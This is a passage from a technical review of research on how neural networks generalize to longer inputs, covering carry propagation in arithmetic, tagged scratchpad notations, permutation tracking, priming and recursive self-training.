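Models needed several times fewer training examples in bases 6 and 12 than in the other bases, and input length did not predict the difference. When the map multiplied by 5 instead, the bases divisible by 5 became easy, and bases 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy also fell as the longest run of digits sensitive to an incoming carry grew. This is good evidence that dependence between columns causes much of the difficulty, regardless of the number's length.

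In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) change the carrying rule while keeping the base. Several rules besides "carry 1" give a consistent arithmetic, and how well simple networks learned each rule depended closely on its structure, including how often it carries. They also state that the training data must include at least enough digits to show every possible carry.

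Multiplication makes that minimum harder to meet. When two *n*-digit numbers are multiplied by hand, a column can contain *n* products of up to 81 each, and the carry can approach 9*n*. Longer numbers therefore produce larger carries as well as longer chains. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows a sign of this in a multiplication transformer. The model's internal states form a ring in the middle columns, where the incoming carry takes many values, but only part of a ring in the lowest columns, where it takes few. Short multiplications produce few carry values, so they would leave much of the ring unused.

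### What frontier models get wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked large commercial models to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. Accuracy fell with length for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code, which still made occasional mistakes.

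Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. One was misalignment, where the model shifts one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, and other lengths leave a short group at the end. The other was the close carry error, where a column totals 9 and the model carries, or totals 10 and the model fails to carry.

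Errors on close carries seemed mostly independent of one another. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were near what a fixed chance of error at each close carry would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes on the last close carry. This suggests that longer sums were harder mainly because they gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

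The test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with long chains, though. Each model received 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100, or 10,000 in total. With the probabilities above, the expected number of chains of seven or more columns in the whole test is about 0.2. A targeted test would use sums like 4,444,447 + 5,555,553 and vary the length of the chain while keeping the length of the numbers fixed.

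### Adders that pass the carry from cell to cell

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update by the same rule, based only on their own states and those of their neighbours. A carry moves through it a short distance at a time, as in written addition, but the intermediate states stay inside the machine. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a 99-parameter binary adder of this kind. The training data were single updates from randomly chosen states of a 16-bit row. These states did not have to come from typical sums, so patterns that occur only in the middle of a long carry could appear as readily as any other.

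The adder rounds every cell to a permitted state after each update, which removes small numerical errors, and stops when nothing changes. Wei tested it on 111…1 + 1, where the carry crosses the entire number. The adder was exact at every length tested, up to a million bits, where the sum took 1,000,001 updates. A random million-bit sum took only 22, because carries in random numbers of that length are unlikely to travel much further than 20 positions. As with the traces for recursive programs, someone who already knows the rule has to supply the correct next states.

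Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, gave their automata less help, training them on the correct answers and leaving the carrying to emerge by itself. The bits sit on a two-dimensional grid, with the lowest bit always in the same place, and wider numbers take up more of the grid. Adders trained on numbers of up to 3, 4, 5 or 6 bits got at least 98% of the answer bits right at every width up to 8. Adders trained on 2 bits got worse as the numbers got wider.

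Two-bit sums can show all eight cases of a binary column, so 2 bits should have been enough if covering the step inputs were sufficient. Zhechev and Walas suggest that 3 bits matters because it is the smallest width with a middle position, which can receive a carry from a lower bit and pass it to a higher one, but they did not test this directly. Three-bit training also has 64 possible sums instead of 16, which could explain some of the difference. Training on three-bit sums in which no carry crosses the middle position would help separate the two explanations.

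The 98% also needs careful interpretation because it is the share of correct bits across random sums. Only about 2% of random eight-bit sums contain a carry chain of six or more columns, so an adder could fail on all of them and still reach that score. Models trained at full width provide better evidence that the automata pass carries along. In these models, a wave moved up the grid during a sum, and each extra bit in the chain delayed the answer by about 3.5 updates. Zhechev and Walas then switched off one of the hidden channels in which cells store information. In one eight-bit adder, 90% of sums without a carry stayed correct, compared with only 18% of those with a chain of three or more bits, though the 90% is based on only ten sums.

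These adders also have a time limit. In training they ran for 64 to 128 updates, and three of the four models tested had lost most of their answers by update 256. At 3.5 updates per bit, a chain of about 35 bits would use up the 128 updates. A longer chain would need more updates than the automaton ever ran in training, even if every local step were familiar. Wei's rounding avoids this by keeping a finished answer from changing.

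### Priming

Jelassi and colleagues proposed a remedy called priming, which adds a few long examples to a training set of short ones. They showed that this worked on multiplication, where relative encoding alone did not help. A model trained on 5,000 products of five-digit and three-digit numbers got none right when the first number had six digits. When 50 of the 5,000 examples were replaced with products of 35-digit and three-digit numbers, the model reached almost 100% at both lengths. Fewer than 25 long examples were not enough. Training on short products first and long ones afterwards took about 1,000 long examples, and the model could then no longer do the short ones.

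The number of long examples needed grows slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 for 1,000 examples to 100 for 100,000. But priming with 35-digit numbers worked at 35 digits and at no other new length, and priming with even lengths worked only at even lengths. The researchers covered every length from 6 to 35 by spreading 500 long examples across the whole range.

Priming therefore loses part of the benefit expected from the reduction argument, because it requires correct answers to hard problems and someone has to know in advance which problem sizes will matter. Both requirements are easy to meet in arithmetic. For research tasks that people can check only with great effort, getting a few dozen correct answers might be feasible, but for tasks that nobody can check, there would be no examples to add.

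Kruthoff's experiments suggest that so few examples can be enough because short sums already teach a model most of the method, even though they don't require the method to work on longer ones. Transformers trained on three-digit sums got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right, but adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data made them nearly perfect. In the models trained without those 100 sums, all the parts needed for carrying were in place about halfway through training, when accuracy on six digits was relatively high. The parts then decayed as the models specialized in three digits. Starting from the halfway point, a short round of training on 500 six-digit sums raised six-digit accuracy to 94% while barely changing the weights.

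## Written arithmetic with marked digits

A model that writes down every carry still has to find the right two digits at each step, and the text it has to search gets longer as the numbers do. In *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, Xiao and Liu (2025) looked for ways to write a calculation so that those digits are as easy to find in a long sum as in a short one. Their solution is to mark the digits used in the next step.

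### Short examples fit many rules

Xiao and Liu start with a theorem about how little short examples can establish. Let *g* be the correct rule for inputs of up to *N* symbols, and treat a shorter input as one with blanks in the unused places. For every larger length *N*′, there are infinitely many functions *f* on inputs of that length such that

*f*(*v*₁, …, *v*_N, 0, …, 0) = *g*(*v*₁, …, *v*_N)

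where 0 is the blank. To build such a function for one extra symbol, take *g* and add any function of the extra symbol that equals zero when the symbol is blank, then cap the result at the limits of the permitted range. The new function agrees with *g* on every short input and can differ from it on longer ones. Some of these functions are almost as smooth as *g*, so a preference for smooth functions doesn't single out the correct rule.

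The rule "add the columns as usual, but ignore everything beyond the seventh" fits every sum of up to seven digits. Papazov and colleagues constructed another such rule, a faulty binary adder. The theorem is elementary and applies to any learner. It means that success on longer inputs must come partly from something other than the short examples, such as the model's design, the training procedure or the notation.

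Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, describe the problem geometrically. They treat a sum of two *n*-digit numbers as a point with *n* coordinates, one for each column, each a pair of digits. Short sums vary only the first few coordinates, so they give no information about how the others affect the answer. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that if two rules agree on all short problems, they have equal error when averaged over every way the truth could continue to longer ones. The correct rule has a lower average error only under a further assumption, such as that every column works the same way.

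This account separates the size of a problem from the length of its text. The sum 1 + 1234 has more columns than 123 + 123 but takes fewer symbols to write. When a model writes out its steps, each coordinate gains a third entry for the answer digit, so the text gets longer but the number of coordinates stays the same. The account also explains why priming can work, since even a few long examples rule out continuations that ignore the extra digits.

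Xiao and Liu's theorem alone doesn't support their conclusion that better position encodings cannot guarantee length generalization, because an encoding can itself supply the missing assumption. Chen and colleagues show this for a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on position. With absolute encoding, the weights among positions beyond the training length end up at zero, so the layer does not use the extra digits. With relative encoding, all pairs of symbols at the same distance share one weight, and the layer generalizes if and only if every distance the rule needs appeared in training. Addition in ordinary notation fails this condition because the distance between the units digits grows with the length of the numbers, from eight places for two seven-digit numbers to 21 for two 20-digit numbers.

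### Windows that always give the same output

Xiao and Liu also assume that each output symbol depends on a few small pieces of the current text, wherever those pieces are. They write a calculation as a series of states, padded with blanks to equal length. To predict the symbol at position *i* of the next state, the model may use a window of *r* neighbouring symbols centred on *i*, called the anchor, and up to *n* − 1 other windows of *r* symbols from anywhere in the current state. Together these windows form a context.

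A context is consistent if the next symbol at the centre of the anchor is the same in every state that contains all of its windows, however long the state is. A notation is (*n*, *r*)-consistent if every position in every state has a consistent context. In symbols,

*S*′[*i*] = ψ(*a*₁ : *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

where *S*′ is the next state, *a*₁ is the anchor, *a*₂ to *a*ₙ are the other windows, and ψ is a single finite lookup table that serves all lengths and positions.

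Ordinary notation for addition is not consistent, because the same local context can require different digits. In the examples here, `c` is a carried 1 and `_` is a blank. After the units column of 123 + 567, the state is `123+567=_c0`. The next step adds 2, 6 and the carried 1, so a 9 replaces the `c`. The windows around the relevant symbols are `_c0`, `123` and `567`. The state `12342+45678=_c0` contains the same three windows, but its next step adds 4, 7 and the carried 1, so a 2 replaces the `c`. Wider windows don't help, because longer numbers can always recreate the conflict.

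Xiao and Liu's remedy is a second line of tags. `I` and `J` stand under the two digits to add next, and `K` stands under the place for the result:

```
123+567=_c0
 I   J   K

12342+45678=_c0
   I     J   K
```

The second state still contains `123` and `567`, but the tags are no longer under the 2 and the 6, so the tagged context from the first state does not occur in it. Three windows of three symbols now determine every output, which makes the notation (3, 3)-consistent. After each step, the model moves all three tags one place to the left. It can find the digits by their tags without knowing how far apart they are.

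### Consistency and coverage

Success requires both consistency, which depends on the notation, and coverage, which depends on the training data. If training used only the digits 0 to 4, the tagged notation would still be consistent, but the training data would not include 7 + 8. Without tags, the training data could include the windows `_c0`, `123` and `567` thousands of times and still not determine the right output, because the same windows would require different outputs in different sums.

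An earlier version of the work, *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (Xiao and Liu, 2024), states the coverage requirement formally. If a step has finitely many possible inputs and training includes them all, some function fits the data and performs every step correctly. If training leaves any out, some other function also fits the data but gets every missing input wrong. If a step has infinitely many possible inputs, errors are always possible. To illustrate this, Xiao and Liu trained a small network to compute angles for points between 0.5 and 2 units from the origin, and its accuracy fell as they tested it on wider rings.

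The main theorem of the 2025 paper requires only that a notation be (*n*, *r*)-consistent. For any such notation, there is a transformer with *n* layers that performs every step correctly at any length. In the construction, the first layer reads the window around each position, and each later layer finds another window and adds it to the context. A lookup table then maps the complete context to the output. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Xiao and Liu acknowledge in a footnote. The construction also requires attention to pick out a single symbol almost exactly, which ordinary attention with fixed weights can't do once the text is long enough.

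Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, come closer to a result about learning. They prove that, in an idealized model of attention, the function with the lowest error on short sequences also has low error on long ones, provided that each output depends on a fixed number of earlier symbols. These relevant symbols must be close together, or the position encoding must give matching symbols the same label, much as a tag would. The proof assumes that all other symbols are random background and that training data is, in effect, unlimited. In their experiments, performance on longer sequences improved steadily as the number of relevant symbols fell.

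### Results with and without tags

Xiao and Liu trained a separate transformer for each task on 12.8 million single steps, with further training for multiplication and division. Each model reads the current state and writes the next one. Each test set contained 1,000 problems, and an answer counted only if it was entirely correct. Problem lengths were spread evenly from 1 to the set's limit for most tasks, but stayed close to the limit for modular arithmetic.

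Untagged addition failed on numbers longer than the seven digits seen in training. The formats designed to be consistent did much better:

| Task | Longest in training | Accuracy by longest problem in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 digits | 30 digits: 100%; 40: 90.0%; 50: 77.5% |
| Multiplication | 5 digits | 10 digits: 100%; 15: 98.9%; 20: 70.0%; 25: 61.4% |
| Division | 5 digits | 10 digits: 100%; 15: 98.8%; 20: 81.4%; 25: 65.7% |
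| Parity | 7 bits | 999 bits: 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 7 | 19 symbols | 99 symbols: 100%; 199: 99.0%; 499: 96.4%; 999: 91.8% |

Multiplication needs far more marking than addition. Its states have 11 lines, with tags for the start and end of each number, the two digits to multiply, and the current place in the answer. One tag moves left through the second number and returns to where it started each time the tag in the first number moves one place. The tags record where the model is in a nested loop.

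The tagged and untagged addition experiments differed in their models as well as their notation. The tagged one used six layers, with every other layer reading only small windows, while the untagged one used three layers. The 2024 version includes a fairer comparison, with three-layer models for both notations. The model failed with the one-line notation, but got every test sum of up to 20 digits right when the two numbers were written one above the other with their columns aligned. The digits to add were then always next to each other, so the model didn't need tags to find them.

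### Why the longest sums fail

The averages in the table understate how quickly accuracy on tagged addition falls as the numbers get longer, because each test set also includes short sums. The model made no mistakes on the set of up to 30 digits, so the failures in the two larger sets presumably came from longer sums. If both numbers in each sum had the same length, accuracy would be about 60% on sums of 31 to 40 digits and 28% on sums of 41 to 50. If the two lengths were drawn independently, it would be about 77% and 55%, with sums grouped by the length of the longer number.

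The individual steps must have become less reliable as the numbers grew, because accumulated errors can't explain the failures. At a constant error rate, the model would have to get at least 0.7% of columns wrong to fail so often on sums of 31 to 40 digits. It would then also have failed on more than a tenth of the 1,000 sums of up to 30 digits, but it got them all right. New kinds of window can't have caused the drop in reliability, because five-digit sums already contain every kind that occurs in 50-digit sums.

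Xiao and Liu blame the way attention spreads over more symbols. An attention layer divides a fixed total weight among all the symbols it reads. If the right symbol gets 150 times as much weight as any other, it receives 87% of the total in a seven-digit sum, where the state has about 24 symbols. In a 50-digit sum, with about 153 symbols, it receives only half, and the rest of what the layer picks up is noise.

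The explanation is plausible because half of the layers in the tagged-addition model read the whole state. It also fits the sudden drop in accuracy after 30 digits, since a weaker signal may do no harm until the noise is strong enough to change the output. However, the direct evidence is limited to one multiplication step, for which Xiao and Liu show that the relevant symbols get less attention weight as the second number grows from 3 to 9 to 18 digits. They did not test whether sharper attention would restore accuracy.

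### Arithmetic modulo 7

Arithmetic modulo 7 is a useful check because it needs only one window. The numbers run from 0 to 6, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. A step carries out every operation that is ready, so (0 + 4 − (2 − 3 × 6)) × (4 + 0) becomes (4 − (2 − 4)) × 4.

The symbols in one operation span at most five places, as in (3 + 2). The model needs four places on either side of a symbol to determine whether it belongs to an operation that is ready, and another four to determine whether any of those neighbours belongs to an operation that comes first. A window of 17 symbols is therefore enough, and the notation needs no tags. Accuracy still fell to 91.8% on expressions of nearly 1,000 symbols.

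Unseen windows could explain this, even though the notation is consistent. With only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and no brackets, there are 7⁹ × 3⁸, or about 260 billion, windows that start with a number. Training contained 12.8 million steps of at most 19 symbols each, so the model saw at most about 240 million windows, less than 0.1% of that total. Most of those windows also ran past the end of the expression and included blanks, because only three positions in a 19-symbol expression have a full window around them, compared with 983 in a 999-symbol expression. The high scores mean that the model handled most unfamiliar windows correctly, but nothing guaranteed that it would handle them all.

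The parity results give some support to this explanation. Parity windows have only two positions, each holding a bit and a tag, so short strings can include every possible case. Accuracy stayed at 100% on strings of up to 999 bits, so a long text alone isn't enough to make such a model fail. Xiao and Liu do not say whether the modular-arithmetic model could attend to symbols outside its window. If it couldn't, spreading attention can't have caused the decline.

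The pattern of failures doesn't establish their cause. From about 200 symbols upwards, failures rose only slightly faster than length, as one would expect if each symbol brought a small chance of a window that the model gets wrong. But at the error rate seen at 200 symbols, the six sets of shorter expressions would have produced about 15 failures in total, and they produced none. Either attention became less reliable as expressions grew, or the longest expressions contained kinds of window that were very rare in shorter ones, such as long runs of closing brackets. Placing windows from the training data inside very long expressions would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still made mistakes on those windows, gaps in the training data could not be the whole cause.

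### Hiding the earlier states

Xiao and Liu's models never see earlier states, because each training example is a single step. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied how much this helps. In their inductive scratchpad, each state depends only on the question *Q* and the state before it:

*s*[*k*] = *g*(*Q*, *s*[*k* − 1])

A mask hides the older states from the model, and renumbering the positions makes every new state start at the same place after the question. The twelfth step therefore has the same form as the second. Resetting the controller's memory had the same effect in recursive programs. Relative position encoding can't replace the renumbering, because the distance between the question and the current state grows with every step.

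The clearest test used a graph of 24 points connected by arrows. The model had to determine whether following the arrows from one named point led to another. Training problems took 6 steps and test problems took 12, but the graph stayed the same size, so the questions did not get longer. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model solved the 6-step problems perfectly but failed on the 12-step ones. With the inductive scratchpad, it generalized to the longer paths.

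Hiding old states doesn't help when the question itself gets longer. Xiao and Liu's untagged addition model also read only the current state but still failed on longer numbers. For addition, Abbe and colleagues therefore put each number in a field of fixed size and filled the unused places with random characters. At every step, both numbers rotate one place to the right, so the next digits to add are always at the right-hand end. After training on numbers of up to four digits, the typical run generalized to 26 digits, and some runs reached 30.

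A more natural format puts random gaps between the digits, and the model writes down each digit's position as it uses that digit. This extended addition from 10 digits to 18. A similar format extended parity from 30 bits to 50, or 55 in some runs.

In a fixed field, a 26-digit sum takes up as much text as a four-digit one. Training covers every position, and attention doesn't have to spread over more symbols as the numbers grow. However, the designer has to choose the maximum length in advance, which here was 30 digits. Tags don't limit the length, but the model's accuracy declines as the text gets longer.

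### Finding a format automatically

In all of these experiments, someone who could already do the calculation designed the format. A 2026 survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, likewise describes inductive scratchpads as building a particular task's structure into the model's workspace. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) still lists extending learned arithmetic to longer numbers as an open challenge.

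Xiao and Liu outline a procedure that could in principle make any notation consistent. Whenever a context allows more than one next symbol, the procedure adds a tag that separates the cases, and repeats this until every context allows only one. But different contexts get different tags, so the number of tags becomes unmanageable. Using the procedure also requires knowing the correct next symbol in each case.

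Abbe and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a model would discover a good format on its own. For a variant of their graph task, and under some technical assumptions, they prove that a transformer trained from random weights can't learn the task efficiently if it has space for intermediate work but no examples of what to write there. The result doesn't cover pretrained language models, which have already seen many written procedures.

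Some methods automate part of the work. Golowich and colleagues train a model to predict a position label along with each new symbol, so it can place the labels itself even when they depend on the input, though the training examples must still include correct labels. Chen and colleagues designed a position encoding that compares how far symbols are from landmarks such as the plus and equals signs, and the model learns which landmarks to use. A model trained with this encoding on four-digit sums was nearly perfect on five-digit ones, while ordinary relative encoding failed. The test numbers were only one digit longer, so this result provides little evidence about much longer numbers.

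A model can also generate the longer examples. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (2025) uses a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. After training on arithmetic problems with up to 15 operators, the looped model generalized to problems with up to 25. Its predicted steps then guide the training of an ordinary chain-of-thought model on longer problems. This resembles priming, except that people don't have to solve the long problems, and the looped model's mistakes can end up in the training data.

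A more general approach is to write every calculation in the same low-level form. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) cites work in which chains of thought that recorded the steps of a Turing machine improved length generalization. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell at a time. Each step follows a rule that depends only on the current cell and on one of a fixed number of internal states. For any procedure a computer can carry out, the set of possible inputs to this rule therefore stays the same as problems get longer. The model still has to find the current cell in a growing text, and someone has to write the machine's program.

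## Tracking permutations over longer sequences

In state tracking, a model starts from a known state, applies a list of actions in order and writes the state after each one. Suppose boxes 1 to 4 hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the actions are to swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 3. The states after each swap are BACD, BDCA and CDBA. Four letters have 24 arrangements and there are six possible swaps, so there are 24 × 6 = 144 combinations of state and action. One-swap problems can include all 144, so longer lists introduce no new combinations.

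Models can still fail on longer lists. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to write every state in a five-box version with at most 32 moves. Each move was one of ten swaps or left everything in place, so the 120 arrangements and 11 moves made 1,320 combinations. Each combination came up about 5,000 times on average in the roughly 400,000 training problems. The model got every 32-move problem right, but only 35.6% at 64 moves, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8% at 256, which is no better than guessing among the 120 arrangements. Errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain the drop, because a rate that left 35.6% correct at 64 moves would leave only 60% correct at 32.

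### Finding the action and applying it

Longer lists also bring unfamiliar positions, which could cause such failures on their own. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, rule this out by studying a one-layer transformer with no position encoding. Their problems consist of short clauses:

```
b = g1(a)   c = g2(b)   d = g3(c)   a = 2   b = 5
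```

The first three clauses list the actions and the last two give the states so far. To write the value of `c`, the model has to find the action clause with `b` on its right-hand side, find the current value of `b`, and then apply `g2` to 5. The attention layer finds the clause and the value, and the feed-forward layer applies `g2`. Variable names link the clauses, so the order of the clauses doesn't matter. When the experimenters shuffled the action clauses, a trained model still found the right ones.

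The feed-forward layer receives only what attention passes on, so applying the action is no harder in a long problem. Finding it is harder because more clauses compete for attention, the problem that Xiao and Liu suspected in tagged arithmetic. At the last step of an *L*-step problem, the model can read 2*L* clauses, and only two of them matter. If each of those two gets *w* times as much weight as any other clause, the share of attention that goes astray is

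(2*L* − 2) / (2*L* − 2 + 2*w*)

With *w* = 99, 1% of attention goes to the wrong place in a two-step problem, but 62% does in a 160-step one. With *w* = 9,999, the share at 160 steps is 1.6%. Both models would look nearly perfect on short problems, so performance on long ones depends on how far training raises *w* after the answers are already right. Huang and colleagues call this attention concentration.

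### One action or many between two states

How far training pushes it depends on the actions. A set of actions is simply transitive if, for any two states, exactly one action takes the first to the second. For example, a dial with six positions can be turned by zero to five places, and only a turn of three places takes it from 2 to 5. These turns form the cyclic group C6.

The symmetric group S5 contains all 120 ways of rearranging the contents of five boxes. Suppose the model follows a single ball and writes only the box it is in. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 move the ball from box 2 to box 5, because the contents of the other four boxes can fill the remaining boxes in any order.

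Distractors are irrelevant clauses whose actions happen to give the right next value. If the ball is in box 2 and should go to box 5, any clause that sends 2 to 5 supports the right answer, even if it belongs to another step. Training penalizes wrong answers, so it does little to teach the model to ignore such a clause. The training error can approach zero while the model still gives some attention to irrelevant clauses. A longer problem has more irrelevant clauses, and most of them support wrong answers.

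Huang and colleagues prove different guarantees for the two kinds of action. Let *d* be the size of the vocabulary, which consists mostly of variable names. For simply transitive actions, a model trained only on one-step and two-step problems gets almost every step right in problems of up to about *d*^*c* steps, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. Its stray attention on the short problems shrinks like 1/*d*^*c*, so the model can handle about *d*^*c* extra clauses. For the symmetric group, stray attention need not shrink as *d* grows, but it stays below a small constant, which is enough to guarantee success at twice the training length.

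Both theorems are about accuracy on a single-step test, and they assume that the two layers train separately and that attention compares only variable names. The doubling result is a guarantee, but the formal theorem doesn't prove that the model fails beyond a constant multiple of its training length. The evidence for that limit comes from experiments.

The number of distractors also explains less than it first appears to. If all actions are equally likely, a random clause sends the current value to the right next one with probability 1/6 in C6 and 24/120 = 1/5 in S5. The difference is larger in the theorems because they assume that the dial has many more positions than there are boxes as the vocabulary grows. Another difference in the proofs may matter more at these small sizes. For the dial, the feed-forward layer learns each pair of action and value separately and gives the action and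 the value equal weight. For the boxes, it treats all the actions that link the same two boxes as a group and relies much more on the action than on the current value. This makes it harder for attention to stay balanced between the two clauses it needs.

Which kind of action a task has depends partly on what the model writes. A poster about the same work, *Transformers Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, classifies permutations of whole arrangements as simply transitive, because exactly one permutation turns a given arrangement into another. Writing all five boxes instead of one ball's position should therefore help, but the ordinary language model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned did this and still failed. Huang and colleagues' theorems treat each state as a single symbol, whereas that model had to write each state in pieces and handle unfamiliar positions.

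### Evidence that finding the action fails

Huang and colleagues trained models on five-step problems and let them continue from their own written steps. The C6 model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, 32 times its training length, while the S5 model generalized only to a modest multiple of that length. C6 has 6 actions and S5 has 120, so the number of actions may account for part of the gap. C120, a cyclic group that also has 120 actions, would be a useful control.

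The attention patterns at 10 and 20 steps support part of the explanation. In the S5 model, attention to the right action clause weakened towards the end of the list, while in the C6 model it stayed fairly even. Attention to the current value was more sensitive to length in the C6 model, yet that model's answers stayed correct. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that reliable attention to the action clause matters most.

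Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested finding the action separately from applying it in a much larger model. A code world model is a language model trained to write the value of every variable after each line of a program. In the test programs, each line rearranged the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, and the errors typically began when the model copied the wrong next line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model got 90% of the final states right after 128 lines. That requires about 99.9% accuracy per step, so the model could apply the actions well but often failed to find them.

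The small set of actions may make the right line harder to find. If all 120 permutations are equally likely, about 6% of the lines in an eight-line program have a duplicate elsewhere in the program, compared with 41% in a 64-line program and 65% in a 128-line one. A model that finds its place by searching for the line it has just executed will therefore find more false matches as programs get longer.

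Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of trouble. Assuming an idealized model of learning and a widely held conjecture about computational complexity, they show that a transformer with standard position encodings and a fixed set of symbols cannot reliably extend S5 tracking to longer problems, even if it writes out its steps. This limit no longer applies if each place in the problem gets a unique marker, so that longer problems have more markers. Kraus and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' result also needs a supply of markers that grows with length, in the form of variable names.

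The states therefore form a closed set, but the step inputs also include names, and longer problems need more names. Huang and colleagues draw the names in short problems at random from the full supply, so short problems can still cover every name. Kraus and colleagues similarly start the markers at a random point in each training problem. On S5, markers let models trained on lengths of up to 30 generalize to about 1.7 times that length. Results improved further when the models wrote each change as an old and a new value, so they did not have to find the latest of several entries for the same place.

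Unique names don't stop attention from spreading. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention must spread in any transformer with a fixed vocabulary once the text is long enough. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which covers greater lengths only as the vocabulary grows. In tests of retrieval from long texts, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) found that sharpening attention after training recovered much of the lost accuracy in models that attend to the whole text. But attention in another architecture stayed stable and retrieval was still poor, so spreading can't explain every failure.

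### Training on the model's own answers

If a model can reliably handle problems twice as long as those in its training data, it can solve them and train on its own solutions. Huang and colleagues call this recursive self-training. They first trained the S5 model on five-step problems with correct answers. It then wrote solutions to 10-step problems, trained on them, and repeated the process at 20 and 40 steps. After three rounds, it was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, like the C6 model.

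The proof tracks the share of attention that goes to the wrong positions. Doubling the problem length at most doubles this share, so if it was small enough before, the model still answers correctly. The model's answers can then serve as correct training labels, and training on them brings the share back down so that the length can be doubled again. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the target length. The feed-forward layer stays fixed throughout because the model can already apply each action.

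The algorithm in the proof also limits the damage from wrong labels. In each round, it trains only on the second answer in the longer problem, so it never needs a correct label for the fortieth step. This works because every step follows the same rule and the model has no positions to learn. The experiments instead trained on whole solutions.

Huang and colleagues took the idea from *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on a wider range of tasks. In that paper, models learned from correct answers to easy problems, then labelled slightly harder ones and trained on a mixture of old and new data. Each round usually added one digit or one step to the problems.

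| Task | Correct labels up to | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units digit first | 16 digits | Near-perfect to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | Collapsed after a few rounds | Over 98% to 70 digits |
| Multiplication, steps written | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% at 6 × 6 digits | Near-perfect to 9 × 9 digits |
| Mazes with 30 points | 9 moves | Collapsed | Successful to 30 moves |

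One filter discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because models often dropped digits or skipped steps on unfamiliar lengths. Another kept only answers that several separately trained models agreed on. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of five models were right 93.3% of the time. In the mazes, agreement among three models worked about as well as a program that checked the solutions. When the program checked only part of each solution, checking every move worked much better than checking the destination.

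Without a filter, mistakes at one length lowered accuracy at the next, which produced still more mistakes. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. When they deliberately added mistakes, answers with missing digits or digits changed by one did more damage than completely random answers. Models also memorized their mistakes. A model's accuracy fell further in later rounds on the 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly. A model could still generalize to longer sums if few enough labels were wrong, and it tolerated more wrong labels after 20 rounds than after five.

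Filtering by agreement between models removes only the mistakes they make independently. If every model makes the same mistake, the filter keeps it, and further training reinforces it. Systematic mistakes are the main concern in the research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, so the filter would offer little protection there.

The method also needs a way to increase difficulty gradually. Going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 multiplication gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. A faster schedule reached 10 × 10 in 19 rounds instead of 41, but they chose its steps by measuring accuracy on the harder problems, which requires knowing the correct answers.

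### Replacing a written state

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested how pretrained models respond to a wrong state in their own work. The study gave 25 open models the four-box task with up to 24 swaps. The worked examples in the prompt had only two to four swaps, but the best model, Qwen3-14B, solved 99.7% of the 24-swap problems. Without written steps, every capable model scored at chance from four swaps onwards.

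Xin then replaced one state in the written solution with a different arrangement and let the model continue. The post-trained Qwen3-14B continued correctly from the wrong arrangement 99.6% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model did so only 18% of the time, mostly because it made other mistakes. No model returned to the true sequence of states more than 6% of the time. These tests used Qwen3 with its thinking mode switched off, so they don't cover models that reason at length before answering.

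The replacement was always one of the 24 familiar arrangements, so this kind of error doesn't produce an unfamiliar state. A capable model therefore applies the remaining swaps almost as reliably as before. The final answer is still wrong, because applying the same swaps to two different arrangements always gives different results. To recover, the model would have to ignore the written state and redo every earlier swap.

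## Recurrent models run past their training length

In the swap experiments, models wrote each state down and read it back as text. A recurrent language model instead keeps a hidden state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In its simplest form,

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

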